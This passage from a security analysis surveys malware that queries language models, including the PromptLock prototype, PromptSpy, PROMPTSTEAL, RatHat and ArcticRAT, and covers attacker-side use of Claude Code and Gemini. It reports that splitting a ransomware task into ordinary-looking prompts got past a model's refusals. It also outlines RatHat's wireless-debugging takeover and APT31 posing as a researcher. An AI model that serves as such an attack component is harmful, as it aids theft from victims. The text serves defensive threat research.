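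These success rates make the prototype look more useful to a criminal than it was. Victims have little reason to pay an attacker who can't restore their files. In eight runs where the smaller model's encryption script worked, the script implemented the cipher correctly only once. The team says an attacker could adapt the decryption program to most of the mistakes, but in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable.

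The larger model always got the cipher right, but it often refused to extract the contents of sensitive files. It completed that step in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90% to 100% for the smaller model. A refusal did not stop the attack. In one test on the server, the larger model refused to extract the files' contents but still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. The team used no special technique to defeat the model's safeguards. Each prompt looked like an ordinary request, and the model never saw the whole plan.

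A full run used about 23,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), which would have cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 API prices. But the experiments began with the malware already on the machine. The prototype had no means of breaking in, spreading to other computers, gaining extra privileges or surviving a restart.

### Was PromptSpy another prototype?

Like PromptLock, PromptSpy appeared on VirusTotal without a known attack. PromptLock shows that a file found there can look like the work of criminals but come from a university.

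However, the New York team focused on the AI and left out most of what a criminal would need around it, while PromptSpy's developers started with working spyware and gave the AI one small job. The New York team also avoided commercial AI services, partly because a provider might revoke its keys or suspend its account. PromptSpy uses Gemini, but its keys can be replaced, which makes sense for someone who expects to lose them.

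Raz and his colleagues also contacted ESET soon after its announcement, but ESET's report on PromptSpy includes no such correction. All this makes an academic origin unlikely, but it doesn't prove that PromptSpy was ready for use. Criminals make prototypes too, and GTIG had described two likely examples before ESET announced PromptSpy.

### Malware that asked a model for code

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding malware that queried language models while running, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. It reported another example, HONESTCUE, in February 2026, a week before ESET announced PromptSpy.

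| Malware | What it asks the model for | Where the malware and the model run | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code, to evade antivirus software | Malware on Windows; Gemini on Google's servers | None seen; GTIG calls it experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Commands that collect system details and copy documents | Malware on Windows; a Qwen model reached through Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models | Yes, by the Russian state-backed group APT28 against Ukraine |
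| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and runs further malware | Malware using Microsoft's .NET framework; Gemini on Google's servers | None reported; probably a proof of concept |

PROMPTSTEAL is the strongest evidence that attackers had a practical use for the technique before PromptSpy. GTIG identified it in June 2025 and describes it as the first malware the group had seen query a language model in live operations. It poses as an image-generation program. While the victim follows the steps to make a picture, the malware gets Windows commands from the model, runs them without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

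PROMPTFLUX was much less complete. One version had a prompt telling Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour, but in the samples with the "Thinking Robot" module, the developer had disabled the function that would install an update. GTIG concluded that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device. PROMPTFLUX is less likely than PromptSpy to stop working when Google retires a model, because it requests "gemini-1.5-flash-latest", a name that points to the newest stable release.

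GTIG suspects that a single person or small group was testing HONESTCUE. One account had submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, and one of the malware's prompts to Gemini was only for a program that prints a greeting. Other prompts were for code that downloads and runs a file. GTIG points out that such a prompt would probably not look malicious by itself, and the same is true of PromptSpy's prompts.

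These programs give the model more freedom than PromptSpy, whose gestures an analyst can find in its code. HONESTCUE receives its second stage as new source code and compiles it in memory, which leaves no copy on disk for a scanner to find. PromptSpy was new mainly because it used a language model on Android to operate the screen. It came at least eight months after PROMPTSTEAL, which also queried a model while running.

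### Android malware after PromptSpy

Cyble's *SURXRAT* (2026) appeared five days after ESET announced PromptSpy. It describes a remote access trojan (RAT) of the same name, which lets an attacker spy on a phone and control it remotely. An Indonesian seller offers the trojan on Telegram and claimed 1,318 registered accounts in January 2026, so it was on sale before anyone had reported on PromptSpy.

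The latest samples download a language model of more than 23 GB from Hugging Face. The download starts when the victim opens one of two versions of the game Free Fire, or another app that the attacker's server specifies. Cyble suggests that the malware's developers may want to slow down the game, make the phone's poor performance look like an ordinary fault, or prepare for future AI features.

The first explanation seems most likely. The seller advertises "network lag manipulation" as a feature, and at 50 megabits per second the download would occupy the connection for about an hour. Very few phones have enough memory to run a model that large, and Cyble does not describe SURXRAT running it. Any file that size would slow the connection just as much, so SURXRAT is poor evidence that Android malware was adopting AI.

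RatHat, which the mobile security company Zimperium described in September, is much closer to PromptSpy. It also converts the contents of the screen to XML, sends them to a generative AI service and receives the centre point of the element to tap (Poireault, 2026, *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data*). Zimperium did not name the service, but a diagram in its analysis suggests Gemini.

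The AI helps RatHat find a named item on the screen, read its label in whatever language the phone uses, and determine when to scroll. This suggests that RatHat's own code still sets what to look for, and the AI finds it. If so, the AI is less independent than "AI-powered" implies, although it can help with more tasks than the AI in PromptSpy, which handles only the lock.

RatHat also gains much deeper access to the phone. According to Arntz, it switches on Wireless Debugging, a feature that lets app developers control a test phone from a computer. Android displays a six-digit pairing code for the developer to enter there. RatHat reads the code from the screen and pairs the phone with itself. It can then run commands with privileges that ordinary apps lack. A hidden background program can also restore the app after the victim deletes it, which makes RatHat far more persistent than an app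 that only keeps its place in the list of recent apps.

RatHat can also work out a PIN without reading the screen. It records where the victim's finger touches the screen and compares those positions with known keypad layouts.

The similarities between RatHat and PromptSpy do not show that the same people made both. RatHat's prompts are in Mandarin and PromptSpy's code contains Chinese debugging text, but the PromptSpy prompt that ESET published is in English. Sending a screen's XML to a model is a fairly obvious way to automate a phone. RatHat's developers could also have copied the idea from ESET's report, which had been public for seven months.

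ArcticRAT, which Zimperium described in November, instead uses xAI's Grok model to search stolen text messages for one-time passwords and account balances. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) and *ArcticRAT Android Malware Uses Grok AI to Analyse Stolen Banking Texts* (Ahmed, 2026) also report this. One-time passwords expire quickly, so fast sorting would help a thief with messages from many phones. The balances could show which victims have the most money.

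A simple program could find many six-digit codes, but a language model can better handle the different wording that banks use. The attackers could also sort the messages on their own server after taking them from the phone. Zimperium writes in its title that ArcticRAT evolved from a "targeted crypto-stealer", so its developers, like PromptSpy's, seem to have added AI to malware they already had.

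Other new Android spyware is notable for abilities unrelated to AI. ESET's *Silent takeover* describes TZRat, which can raise its own privileges and stream the victim's screen without a notification or a request for consent. ESET's summary mentions no language model, though it could have omitted a minor AI component. The abilities ESET highlights are conventional, and most spies would find them more useful than PromptSpy's automatic lock.

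### AI on the attacker's side

Attackers can also use a model on their own computers and send only the resulting commands or files to the victim. CyberScoop describes a case from August 2025 in which a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations. The agent helped gather passwords and break into networks, and made some of the decisions about which data to steal.

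In another example, from GTIG's February report, the Chinese state-backed group APT31 posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets and plan how to test them.

The AI systems in Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2026 report run on the attackers' side rather than inside malware on the victim's device. Attackers can therefore switch models freely and correct a bad answer before acting on it. The victim's device also doesn't have to contain a prompt or an API key, which analysts could extract and report to the provider.
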